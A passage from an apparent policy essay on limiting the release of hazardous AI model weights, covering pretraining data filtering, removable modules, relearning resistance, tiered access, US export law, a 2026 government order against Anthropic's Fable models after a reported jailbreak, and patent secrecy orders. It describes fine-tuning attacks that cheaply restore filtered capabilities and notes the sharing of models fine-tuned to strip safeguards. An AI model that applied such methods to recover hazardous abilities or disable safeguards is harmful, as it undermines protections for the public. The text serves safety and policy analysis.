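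Another limit is that filtering seems to work for broad areas of scientific knowledge but not for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text or agreeing to harmful requests. Casper and colleagues report that one attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective, and they consider it an open question whether filtering can separate attack from defence in cybersecurity.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

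Running ten thousand steps is inexpensive. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone with a suitable dataset could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard for less than $100 of computing.

The dataset is the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues note that the collection of documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make, and that a truly dangerous collection might be harder to assemble. An amateur probably couldn't do it, but filtering also has to stop skilled people, because one of them could restore the capability and publish the altered weights for everyone else. People already share thousands of open models fine-tuned to disable safeguards.

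For biology models, even the dataset may not be much of an obstacle. These models learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. Another team later fine-tuned Evo 2 on genomes of the excluded kind and improved some of the abilities the exclusion was meant to limit. Nobody trained an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the lost ability came back.

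Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, filled this gap by training protein models of up to 3 billion parameters, some on all the available proteins and others without viral ones. On one task, predicting the effects of mutations, the filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. The filter was therefore quite selective, although most of the loss came from a single family of viruses.

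Withholding the proteins was also easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on them restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but was about $80 even for the largest model. Scientists share viral sequences for ordinary research, so a developer can't count on them being hard to find.

### Put the hazard in a removable part

Filtering depends on labeling the dangerous material in an enormous collection of text, which *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) calls a critical challenge. Removing whole documents also discards harmless passages, so *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes removing individual words or phrases instead. Another approach keeps the dangerous text in the training data but tries to store what the model learns from it in one part of the model.

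Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), at the consultancy AE Studio and Anthropic, developed a method of this kind in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. They add small modules to the layers of an ordinary model, one for each sensitive subject. Training on a virology paper always updates the virology module but only sometimes updates the shared part of the model. Training on general text always updates the shared part, and occasionally a random module is switched on so that the shared part learns to work with or without it. After training, the developer can delete the virology module and keep the rest.

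Researchers tested removable modules in a model with 800 million parameters. The modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for a company's private code. Deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering the training data did. One training run produced five versions of the model, which would have taken five runs with filtering. In tests on models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module caused a greater loss of the targeted knowledge in larger models.

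Modules also worked better when labels were incomplete. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, a filtered model did as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training, while the modular model did only as well as one 60% of the way through. This is probably because once a module has specialised in a subject, it absorbs much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

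For an open release, the developer would delete the hazardous modules before publishing the weights. In July, when Anthropic set out its position on open models, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make them safer. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar design that would combine vetted access with open weights by giving authorised users the full model and the public a version with some parts removed. One drawback is that the removed parts still exist and someone might steal them, which isn't a risk with a filtered model.

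The evidence on tampering is also more limited than the evidence on filtering. Roland and colleagues attacked their models with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 1/600 of what O'Brien and colleagues used. They expect a more determined attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They haven't tested the largest models or the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. They also accept that perhaps no method can separate a dangerous skill from a closely related useful one.

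### Make relearning harder

Some researchers try to make a model resist learning the subject that was filtered out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues added documents full of false biology to that data. This barely helped, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous subject, perhaps because even false biology made the models more familiar with the field.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) made a more successful attempt in *DETER*, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They filtered out the fifth of their training text that was most medical. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step in the opposite direction on some of the removed documents, so that the model got worse at predicting medical text. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one.

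In the largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, the treated version needed 20 times as much text to catch up as a model that had only been filtered. In the smallest, it needed three times as much, so the method may work better as models grow. But the treated model still caught up after 2.1 million tokens, roughly the length of 15 to 20 books. On medical questions, its advantage over word-by-word filtering disappeared by the end of the attack.

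Filtering alone withstood only 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning in this experiment, compared with 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*. Glarou and Jaggi used smaller models and measured how well those models predicted medical papers instead of how well they answered questions. A claim that a model resists a certain amount of fine-tuning therefore means little without a description of the test.

Reviewers also have a theoretical reason not to rely on inspecting the training data. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows that complete filtering doesn't determine how quickly a model will learn the missing material later. Two models can behave identically and contain nothing from the removed documents, yet one can relearn the subject faster. Reviewers would therefore have to attack the finished model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

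Filtering is cheap enough that developers of capable open models should normally do it, at least for biology. It would stop casual misuse and slow some serious attempts. But filtering wouldn't make it safe to publish a model that could cause a catastrophe if somebody spent a few thousand dollars restoring what was removed.

### The tiered-release proposal

In *Beyond the Binary*, the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes combining several of these options. Developers would open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay open. Those above a danger threshold but with clear scientific value would go to verified researchers, either as downloads or in sandboxes. Government AI safety institutes would lead the work on thresholds and tests, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons.

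The proposal doesn't set the thresholds, so two reviewers could accept all of it and still disagree about every difficult model. Developers already disagree: in 2025 Anthropic treated its closed model Opus 4 as possibly able to help people make weapons of mass destruction, while DeepSeek published a version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure danger, as *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges, but restricting a model to a tier does little if another company will publish an equally dangerous one.

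Supporters of openness could also object that verified access favours people with credentials. A university would probably qualify, but a new company competing with the model's developer might not. The think tank accepts that some models may never fit into any open tier, leaving most of the world without access to them, and says this may be the safest course. It also admits that the system would need ongoing funding and staff.

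A more technical objection is that the plan relies on safeguards improving enough to allow more openness later. One of its examples is TAR, a training method meant to resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues decided not to use TAR because it was expensive and delicate, and because in earlier tests it had resisted fine-tuning poorly and damaged other abilities. Özcan and colleagues, who also wrote *Beyond the Binary*, concede that critics have found such weaknesses but think it is too early to dismiss these methods.

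The basic idea, which closely resembles having three types of secrecy order, still holds despite these objections, but a model's tier should depend on tests of what an attacker could make from it, and the vetting rules should not exclude small companies. For a model with dangerous hacking skills, a sensible default would be to give vetted defenders access first and then release it more widely. For a model that could substantially help someone start a pandemic, a sensible default would be hosted access with its biology capabilities restricted, since nobody has yet shown that a capability left out of published weights will stay out.

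The table leaves out the demand for a say in decisions because any of these options can meet that demand if the developer or government lets others help make the choice.

| Option | What is withheld | Claims for openness that survive | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release | Everything | Payment for shared work, through taxes | Yes |
| Structured access | Weights, and usually data and methods | Cheap use and some outside scrutiny | Yes |
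| Vetted access to a hosted model | Weights from everyone, and hazardous uses from the public | The same, with fuller use for approved defenders and researchers | Yes |
| Weights for vetted holders | Weights from the public | Close study, and a secure supply for approved bodies | Only if holders cooperate and no copy leaks |
| Staged release | Less at each stage | All of them, after a delay | Until the weights are public |
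| Data, methods or test results only | Weights | Part of the demand for scrutiny | No |
| Weights without the hazardous capability | The hazardous knowledge or module | Most of them, for ordinary uses | No, and others may restore the capability |

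## Find a legal power that reaches publication

A US agency can't block the publication of weights unless a law gives it the power. The power to issue secrecy orders doesn't help, because it depends on a patent application. Export controls and nuclear secrecy law come closer to applying, but Congress designed neither for a file that a private company wants to post online, and courts might strike down either one as a restriction on speech.

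### Why secrecy orders don't apply

Nestor explains that review under the Invention Secrecy Act begins when somebody files a patent application. A developer who uploads weights hasn't filed one, so officials have no application to put a secrecy order on. AI companies do patent some of their methods, and an order on one of those applications could stop a company from disclosing that method, but it wouldn't let officials hold back a model for being dangerous.

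Ordinary classification doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't cover a private company's own weights.

### Export controls and published information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which goods, software and technical information need a licence to leave the country. Its rules also cover "deemed exports". If a company in California gives controlled technology to a Chinese engineer in the next office, the law treats this as an export to China.

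Posting weights for anyone to download sends them abroad, but export regulations have long excluded published information. They generally stop applying to unclassified software or technology once a developer makes it freely available to the public. A developer might therefore need a licence to send controlled weights to one laboratory in Shanghai, but not to publish them for the whole world. The exclusion seems perverse for a dangerous model but makes more sense for scientific papers, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects it to the constitutional protection of free access to information.

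BIS can narrow the exclusion. Since 2020, export controls have covered files that a 3D printer or similar machine can use directly to make the main part of a gun, even when somebody posts them online. A machine can also use weights directly, so BIS could write a similar exception for models with a hazardous capability.

It chose not to when it first wrote a rule for weights. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The rule exempted open-weight models and any closed model less capable than the best open one. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) attributes the exemption for open models to the fact that weights can't be contained once they are published. That is a good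 reason not to chase existing copies, but it doesn't explain why a developer should be free to publish the first one.

In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation". Reddie and Chris McGuire, the latter on ChinaTalk, describe the control on weights as unenforced, while Harvard Law Review treats it as gone. Either way, the government wasn't using it a year later, when officials decided that an AI model had become a security threat.

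### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could access the company's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The restriction applied inside and outside the United States and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationalities, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

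Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a jailbreak, a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive told the government about it. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He claimed the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work.

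Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the demonstration the company had reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Government and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a method that worked broadly. Anthropic didn't think any company could prevent every narrow jailbreak, and argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. This is a marginal-risk argument, and a good one if the facts are right. Outsiders couldn't check them because the letter gave no details of the threat.

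The order also surprised people who had followed the government's policy. Ten days earlier, the White House had chosen a voluntary review of new models and said it had no plan for compulsory licences, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

BIS had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation, and BIS had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. This one relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence uses in a few countries, including China and Russia. But it restricted everyone who was not a US citizen or lawful resident, and didn't specify which military uses it was meant to prevent.

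### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The legal argument depends on what Anthropic was said to be exporting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers whether the export was the weights, the model's answers, or access to the running model.

Model weights fit the law best, because they are the technology itself. But Anthropic's weights never left its servers, so a control on weights would have affected its foreign employees but not its customers. Individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build a cyber weapon. That theory would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't catch them. The order went further and restricted access to the models as a whole.

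Harvard Law Review doubts that access is enough for a deemed export, which requires a "release" of technology. BIS said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access doesn't count as a release. A customer who types a question and reads the reply never sees the weights or the code. BIS has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules.

The Commerce Department's best reply is to point to distillation, in which somebody trains a new model on an existing model's answers, but it is hard to see why that possibility should make a chat with Fable a deemed export. If a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it enough questions, access starts to look like a slow transfer of the technology. However, the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source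 code from it.

Congress seems to have had the same doubt. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. Rozenshtein treats this as a sign that existing law didn't clearly cover such use, although he found the order's legal basis plausible overall. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer was more sympathetic to the government, arguing that officials who fear a dangerous leak should stop it first and settle the technical dispute later.

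Even a lawful order would have been hard to enforce. The R Street Institute points out that a foreign user can hide their location with a commercial privacy service, and that the order did not stop an American from using the model and forwarding the answers abroad.

The government could also try to restrict publication through sanctions law. The Treasury Department has banned the supply of some cloud services to Russia, so it has already treated remote services as something it can restrict. But Congress has barred the president from using the emergency powers behind these sanctions to control "informational materials". A developer could argue that weights are informational materials, and the argument gets stronger if the developer gives them away to the public.

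### How the case ended

On 23 June Legion, a customer, sued the US over the shutdown. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Legion as an American company that makes software for lawyers and whose developers include Canadians working from Canada. Legion called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". More than 100 cybersecurity researchers had also objected because the shutdown was hampering defensive work (Cyber Security News, 2026).

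Three days after the lawsuit, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners", including their foreign employees, to use Mythos 5. On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether, and Fable returned the next day. Anthropic had agreed to look for and report security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and work with officials on how it would release current and future models.

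Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that it was unclear what technical or policy changes had satisfied the Commerce Department. Lifting the restrictions removed most of the reason for a judge to decide whether the original order was lawful. Officials therefore gained promises about future models without having to prove they could demand them. The same month, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers after a government request, apparently without a formal order.

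The order took effect in hours only because Anthropic ran the models itself. If Anthropic had already published Fable's weights, it could not have switched off the copies. Export law fits weights better than hosted access, but the government can enforce an order much more easily against hosted access. To stop an open release, officials would have to act before publication and find a way around the exclusion for published information.

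### Where export controls can still work

*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work if officials apply them at the points in the supply chain where someone still has control.

The sale of advanced chips is the clearest point of control in current law, and the US government uses export controls on AI almost entirely there. Chip controls can make it harder for a foreign developer to train a dangerous model or for a foreign group to run a very large one. The transfer of unpublished weights is another point of control, because a company can still refuse to send them. Rented computing could be a third if Congress gave BIS clear authority over remote use.

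None of these stops an American company from publishing a model at home, and a terrorist can download it without leaving the country. Export law is a sensible way to keep technology from a foreign army, but it was never meant to keep a weapon from everyone. Just Security similarly objects that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which would destroy the openness of the release while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

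### Secret from the moment of creation

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, Congress created a category called Restricted Data, which it kept in the 1954 version of the act. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of nuclear material for them, and the use of that material to generate energy, unless officials have removed the data from the category. The data doesn't have to cross a border or appear in a patent application to be covered. A physicist who works out a bomb design alone at home has created Restricted Data, even if no official knows about it. People often call such information "born secret".

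This is the closest existing model for a power over privately developed weights, and people have discussed copying it. The investor Marc Andreessen said in late 2024 that Biden administration officials had told him they could classify the mathematics behind AI, as earlier governments had classified parts of physics. His claim is a critic's account of private meetings, not a published plan. A March 2024 report that the State Department commissioned from Gladstone AI recommended that the government urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences.

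Copying the Atomic Energy Act directly would work badly, because the Act defines Restricted Data by subject. A physicist generally knows when a calculation is about bombs, but a developer may not know that a general-purpose model can help with biological weapons until somebody tests it. If the weights were secret from birth, sharing them with an outside tester could be a crime. Early nuclear scientists had a milder version of this problem. Many couldn't tell what they were allowed to discuss, and some asked for a published list of unrestricted topics.

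A later exception to the nuclear rules would suit AI better. Officials let researchers work openly on some new ways of separating isotopes, the process used to enrich uranium, until the work showed a reasonable potential for producing useful quantities of nuclear material. A law on model weights could similarly impose secrecy when a model failed a defined test.

The government has already tried to extend its control over publication to cryptography. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing encryption research might break arms export rules. The following year, Justice Department lawyers advised that using those rules to license such publications was unconstitutional. The NSA's director considered asking Congress for a new power, but settled for asking researchers to submit papers voluntarily. The voluntary system lasted about a decade, until businesses and civilian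 researchers were doing too much cryptography for it to work. AI is already at that stage, with far more commercial research than cryptography had in the 1970s.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government tested the born-secret rule in court in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had used unclassified sources and interviews to work out the basic design of the hydrogen bomb. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish his article and sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check. The department said the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

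Judge Robert Warren blocked the article in March. He accepted that it probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb faster. He also weighed the harm to press freedom from wrongly blocking the article against the possibility that wrongly allowing it would lead to "thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

The magazine appealed, but before the court ruled, a newspaper in Madison published a letter from another amateur researcher, Chuck Hansen, with much the same information. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn. The injunction had lasted about six months, and no higher court ever decided whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

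Weights are much closer to a finished product than Morland's article was, so the government would have a stronger case for blocking a model that could guide an amateur through making a virus. But Warren's reasoning could justify blocking almost anything, because a large enough imagined disaster will outweigh any loss of free speech. A judge who applied it to AI would need evidence about the probability of the disaster as well as its size.

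### How much proof a court would want

US courts presume that a prior restraint, a legal ban on speech imposed before publication, is unconstitutional. The leading case concerns the Pentagon Papers, a secret government history of the Vietnam War that newspapers began to publish in June 1971. The Nixon administration asked the courts to stop them, but the Supreme Court refused by six votes to three because the government hadn't met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint.

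The justices didn't agree on what would justify blocking publication. Justice Potter Stewart would have required proof that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Justice William Brennan's test was at least as strict, and his example of a sufficient danger was a threat to the safety of a troopship already at sea.

The government would struggle to show that a hazardous model meets either test. In the earlier worked example, a release did more harm than good once it added roughly one chance in 3,750 a year of a deadly pandemic. A court that required near-certain harm would have to allow that release, since there would be no attack in most years. The harm would also come later and through someone else's crime. If weights count as fully protected speech, the government may therefore be unable to block releases that carry a small chance of catastrophe,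 the kind of risk that worries people most.

An AI agency would have a stronger case under a statute about model weights than under an export regulation that wasn't written to cover them. Stewart and another justice in the majority, Byron White, noted that Congress hadn't authorised the courts to stop the newspapers from publishing. In the *Progressive* case, Congress had given the courts that power through the Atomic Energy Act, and Warren treated this as an important difference.

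### Whether code and weights are speech

The best guide to how courts might treat weights is the fight over encryption software. In the 1990s the government let people export Bruce Schneier's *Applied Cryptography*, a printed book containing encryption code, but did not let them export the same code on a disk, which a computer could use immediately. A federal judge upheld the refusal in 1996.

Other judges gave code more protection. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the government said he needed an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled that source code, the version that programmers write and read, was expressive, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court later withdrew this decision so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before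 they did. In 2000 another appeals court, in *Junger v. Daley*, also held that the constitution protects source code.

Code that counts as protected speech can still be regulated. In 2001 a third appeals court upheld an order against a magazine that had posted a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs. The judges agreed that the program was speech, but they applied a more lenient test because the law targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. Under this test, a restriction must serve an important public interest and must not burden much more speech than necessary.

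Supporters of open weights rely on these cases. As Lawfare reports, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and a group of academics told the government that courts might find that export controls on publishing weights "implicate the First Amendment" and hinder scientific discussion. Researchers share weights so others can check and extend their work. Developers also make many choices about what a model should say, and millions of people use models to help them write, so on this view banning a model is somewhat like banning a printing press.

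The opposing argument is that weights communicate nothing to a reader. A programmer can learn how source code works by reading it, but nobody can read billions of numbers and find an argument in them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* contends that a law against transmitting dangerous weights would regulate what the weights do, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such restrictions even on source code, which is much more expressive. In Bernstein's case, the court limited its ruling to source code and left open whether object code, which weights resemble more closely, was speech.

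The second argument seems stronger for the weights themselves. The printing-press comparison still matters, because a law that kept ordinary people from using capable models would restrict how they speak, even if the files express nothing. The outcome would probably depend on whether a court focused on the weights' function or their expression. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) also examine this distinction in *Securing the Weights*. A ban limited to weights that failed a test for biological weapons could well survive the more lenient standard. A ban on all powerful open models would be harder to defend, because most of what it suppressed would be harmless. Papers explaining how to build a model are plainly speech, so any attempt to keep them secret would face the stricter standard.

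### Why courts have hardly tested secrecy orders

If a ban on publishing weights might be unconstitutional, a secrecy order on a private invention might be too. Nestor argues that such an order may be a prior restraint that fails the standard in the Pentagon Papers case. The statute's vague test of detriment to national security is much easier to meet than the tests Justices Stewart and Brennan applied in that case.

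The government can reasonably defend many secrecy orders. Most cover inventions by its own staff or contractors, who have usually agreed to keep secrets as part of the job. Even a private inventor chose to apply for a patent and could have published first. But this last point is awkward for the government, because it means that an inventor who applies before publishing is worse off than one who simply publishes. US law lets inventors apply for a patent up to a year after publishing, and Nestor thinks a reform that took effect in 2013 weakened secrecy orders by protecting more early disclosures.

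Courts have had few chances to rule on any of this. Few private inventors receive orders, and they rarely sue. An inventor who wants an order lifted must first petition the patent office and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, often without knowing why the agency objected. In court, the government can invoke the state secrets privilege to withhold evidence, and no one can sue it without its consent. The Invention Secrecy Act gives that consent for compensation claims, but a judge can decide those without ruling on whether the order was constitutional.

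Nestor also worries that inventors can't get a constitutional argument heard while the secrecy order lasts, and may lose the right to bring it once the order ends. She wants the law to preserve their claims, much as it can pause a deadline for suing, and wants courts to have better ways to hear cases about inventions that are still secret. She argues that the present obstacles may themselves violate due process.

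An AI company would find it easier to sue, because it would have money and lawyers and could usually show what it had lost. But it might still prefer a quick settlement with officials who can affect its next release, as the Fable case suggests. Government concessions have also ended cases early. Officials dropped the *Progressive* lawsuit, relaxed the encryption rules during Bernstein's case and withdrew the Fable order a week after Legion sued. Each decision was sensible, but together they left the government's powers almost as unclear as before.

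### What a new law would need

The legal uncertainty is a good reason for Congress to write a statute covering model weights. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a process if the government is going to treat leading models as security assets. Anthropic, which has the most recent cause for complaint, says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

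*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), which required film censors to decide quickly, to go to court if they wanted to stop a film, and to prove that the film was unprotected. Applying the same rules to weights would add little burden for the government if its evidence was good, and would make the law much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge.

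The statute should apply before the weights are public. It should define the hazardous capability by a test, so that developers can find out whether it covers their model, and it should let them share the weights with approved testers in the meantime. It should not cover research papers.

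## Provide appeal, compensation and an end date

A restriction may be justified when officials impose it but not after the technology has spread or the danger has passed. The owner then needs a way to get it lifted, and may deserve payment for the lost time. US patent law provides a petition, an appeal, a claim for compensation and a yearly review of every secrecy order. None of these works well, mainly because the agency that asked for the order has much control over the result.

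### Asking for an order to be lifted

An inventor who objects to a secrecy order can petition the Commissioner for Patents to rescind it. An inventor who thinks the order is futile must set out all the facts that make it so (Maune, 2012, *Patent Secrecy Orders*). If the commissioner refuses, the inventor has 60 days to appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

In practice the USPTO forwards each petition to the defence agency concerned, so the officials who wanted the order, rather than the commissioner, judge the complaint about it. The USPTO's manual suggests that inventors contact the agency directly and discuss changes to the application that would make the order unnecessary.

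James Constant's case gives some idea of how long it takes to challenge a secrecy order. Constant had invented a way of encoding radar signals to identify vehicles, and he received a secrecy order on 18 May 1970. He petitioned against it five days later, and the refusal came about eleven months after that. He appealed in June 1971, and the order ended that August, after 15 months.

The USPTO expects only about five petitions a year to rescind an order, though 6,471 orders were in force at the end of fiscal year 2024. Many owners are government bodies or contractors that may not want to publish anyway, and private inventors may see little point in arguing with an agency that hasn't given its reasons. The expense probably isn't what stops people, since the office estimates that a petition takes three hours of a lawyer's time, or about $1,341. In the video *Your patent sucks*, patent attorney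 Hansen (2026) complains that an inventor can't simply ask a judge to lift the order.

### Two routes to compensation

The U.S. Code's *Title 35—Patents* lets inventors claim compensation for the damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. They can't claim for inventions they made while working full-time for the government.

Once the patent office finds that an invention deserves a patent, the inventor can apply for compensation from the agency behind the secrecy order. If the two sides can't agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. Alternatively, the inventor can wait until the order ends and the patent issues, then sue directly in the Court of Federal Claims.

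Suppose an agency thinks an order has cost an inventor $1 million, and the inventor thinks it has cost $3 million. The agency can offer to settle for the full $1 million. If the inventor refuses, the agency can pay up to $750,000, and the inventor can sue for the rest of the $3 million. Maune argues that the cap takes a quarter of the invention's value and forces people into court to recover it. This criticism is a little unfair, because the cap doesn't apply to settlements, and an inventor who refuses to settle may still get most of the agency's figure during the dispute. A more serious weakness is that the agency decides how much the claim against it is worth.

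The first route can also take years to become available. Otto Halpern, a physicist, filed his application in March 1945 and learned that his claims were allowable in July 1951, according to District Judge Edelstein (1957) in *Halpern v. United States*. If an agency shows that even examining an application would be dangerous, the commissioner must keep it sealed. Nobody can then find that the invention deserves a patent, so the inventor's right to apply to the agency apparently never begins. The two applications that were too sensitive for cleared examiners in 1980 would have had this problem.

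### Proving a loss in secret

In 1980 the House Committee on Government Operations wrote that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real", and Nestor repeated this judgment in 2026. Maune cites the committee's finding that inventors filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department between 1945 and 1979, nine of which led to payment.

Constant's lawsuit set the standard of proof for compensation. The government argued that he couldn't claim any because the order had ended before it delayed his patent. In 1980 Judge Davis called the statute "somewhat baffling" but ruled that Constant could sue, since Congress seemed to want every inventor under an order to have some remedy. Davis added that Constant would need "real concrete evidence of damage", a phrase from the 1951 congressional hearings, although the statute requires only "damage".

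Constant then lost his case. He claimed that the order had held him back at a critical time for vehicle identification, when he needed to attract customers. The trial judge found that he hadn't built or tested the complete system before the order ended, that his proposals to companies had produced no contracts, and that no American market for such systems had developed. Constant couldn't even recover the legal fees he had spent getting the order lifted.

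This decision was defensible on the facts. American toll roads later adopted electronic tags, but mostly after his patent would have expired in 1989. The rule is much harder on an inventor whose order lasts for decades. The best evidence of lost sales is a record of what customers were willing to pay, but an inventor under a strict order commits a crime by telling customers about the product. Courts have since cited Constant's case when dismissing claims over sensors in aircraft wing skins and a stealth bow thruster for ships.

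A few inventors do get paid. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* lists a $63,000 settlement in 2015.

Farrand Optical, which had developed a military sight, did much better at first. In 1954 it rejected a $30,000 offer from the Defense Department as "grossly inadequate", and a trial court later awarded it more than $650,000. An appeals court reversed the award in 1962 because Farrand had sued in the wrong court (*Patents-Procedure-Applicability of Invention Secrecy Act Where Government Use of Invention is Authorized*, *Michigan Law Review*). When the appeals court ruled again in 1963, eight years had passed since Farrand sued and 14 since it first asked for compensation. Even an inventor with a known customer and actual sales could spend that long arguing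 about which court should hear the claim.

### Delay and state secrets

An inventor who first seeks compensation from the agency must usually give it a chance to answer before suing, but the statute sets no deadline. In February 2002, an inventor named Linick applied for a patent on a munition with a correctable trajectory, and he received a secrecy order that August. The patent office told him in December 2007 that the invention was otherwise ready for a patent. The Army then gave no substantive reply to his compensation claim for nearly three years. When he sued, the government argued that he hadn't finished the administrative process.

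The court rejected this argument, since it would have let the Army prevent a lawsuit by doing nothing. But the judge only sent the claim back to the Army for 60 days, with a proposed answer due in March 2011, nine years after Linick applied for the patent. Other inventors have lost on the same point. In *Stein v. United States*, a court decided that nine months was too short a wait, and the inventors in *Hornback v. United States* lost because they hadn't completed the process. Maune proposes a limit of two years, after which the inventor could sue.

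Secrecy also complicates trials. In *Halpern v. United States*, the government asked the judge to dismiss Halpern's claim or postpone it indefinitely because the secrecy order was still in force. The appeals court remarked in 1958 that Congress had set out the claims procedure with "a majestic simplicity that disregards the manifold problems". It ruled that Halpern could sue while the order lasted, and that a judge could hold the trial behind closed doors if this didn't seriously risk revealing military secrets. Halpern already knew how his invention worked, so he needn't have learned anything new about it from a closed trial.

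To claim compensation, an inventor often needs to know what the government did with the invention, which may be secret separately from the invention itself. Eugene Clift, who had invented an encryption system, asked for government documents to support his claim, but the government refused under the state secrets privilege. In *Clift v. United States* (1979), Judge Friendly upheld the refusal for the time being but thought the trial judge had been too quick to dismiss the whole case.

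Isaacs and Farley (2009), in *Privilege-Wise and Patent (and Trade Secret) Foolish*, describe a dispute in which government secrecy made it harder for inventors to prove their case, even without a secrecy order. Three inventors gave Lucent their drawings of a coupling for underwater cables, which the company wanted for a classified Navy project. Lucent offered $100,000 for a licence, but the inventors sued. The government admitted that Lucent had made 36 prototypes but refused to reveal the design the Navy finally chose, so the inventors couldn't show whether the Navy was using their idea. Isaacs and Farley want judges to let plaintiffs see such evidence under strict safeguards, and to end a case only when no safeguard would be enough.

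### The government's side

The government has good reasons to resist compensating inventors for speculative losses. In the 2000s an inventor named Farag applied for a patent on what he described as a cheap, fast way to enrich uranium, and asked for a secrecy order himself. The agencies refused. He sued to force them to impose one, then added a demand for $500 million, the amount he thought they would have owed him under an order. The suit failed, but a system that accepted inventors' own estimates would attract more claims like it.

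Many military inventions also have only one likely buyer. If that buyer is the US government, a secrecy order that blocks other sales may cost the inventor little, and the statute provides separate payment for government use. Patent law can extend a patent's term to make up for the delay the order causes. Davis also noted that the statute covers losses for which the Constitution wouldn't require compensation.

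Maune replies that the government can't suppress an invention as important and then call it worthless. That doesn't follow, because an invention can be dangerous without having any lawful market, as a better nerve gas would be. But his answer to the problem of proof is reasonable. He proposes that the government pay everyone under an order at least their patent fees and legal costs, plus a royalty based on how useful, new and important the invention is. Inventors could prove their costs with receipts, without having to speculate about a market.

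### How orders accumulate

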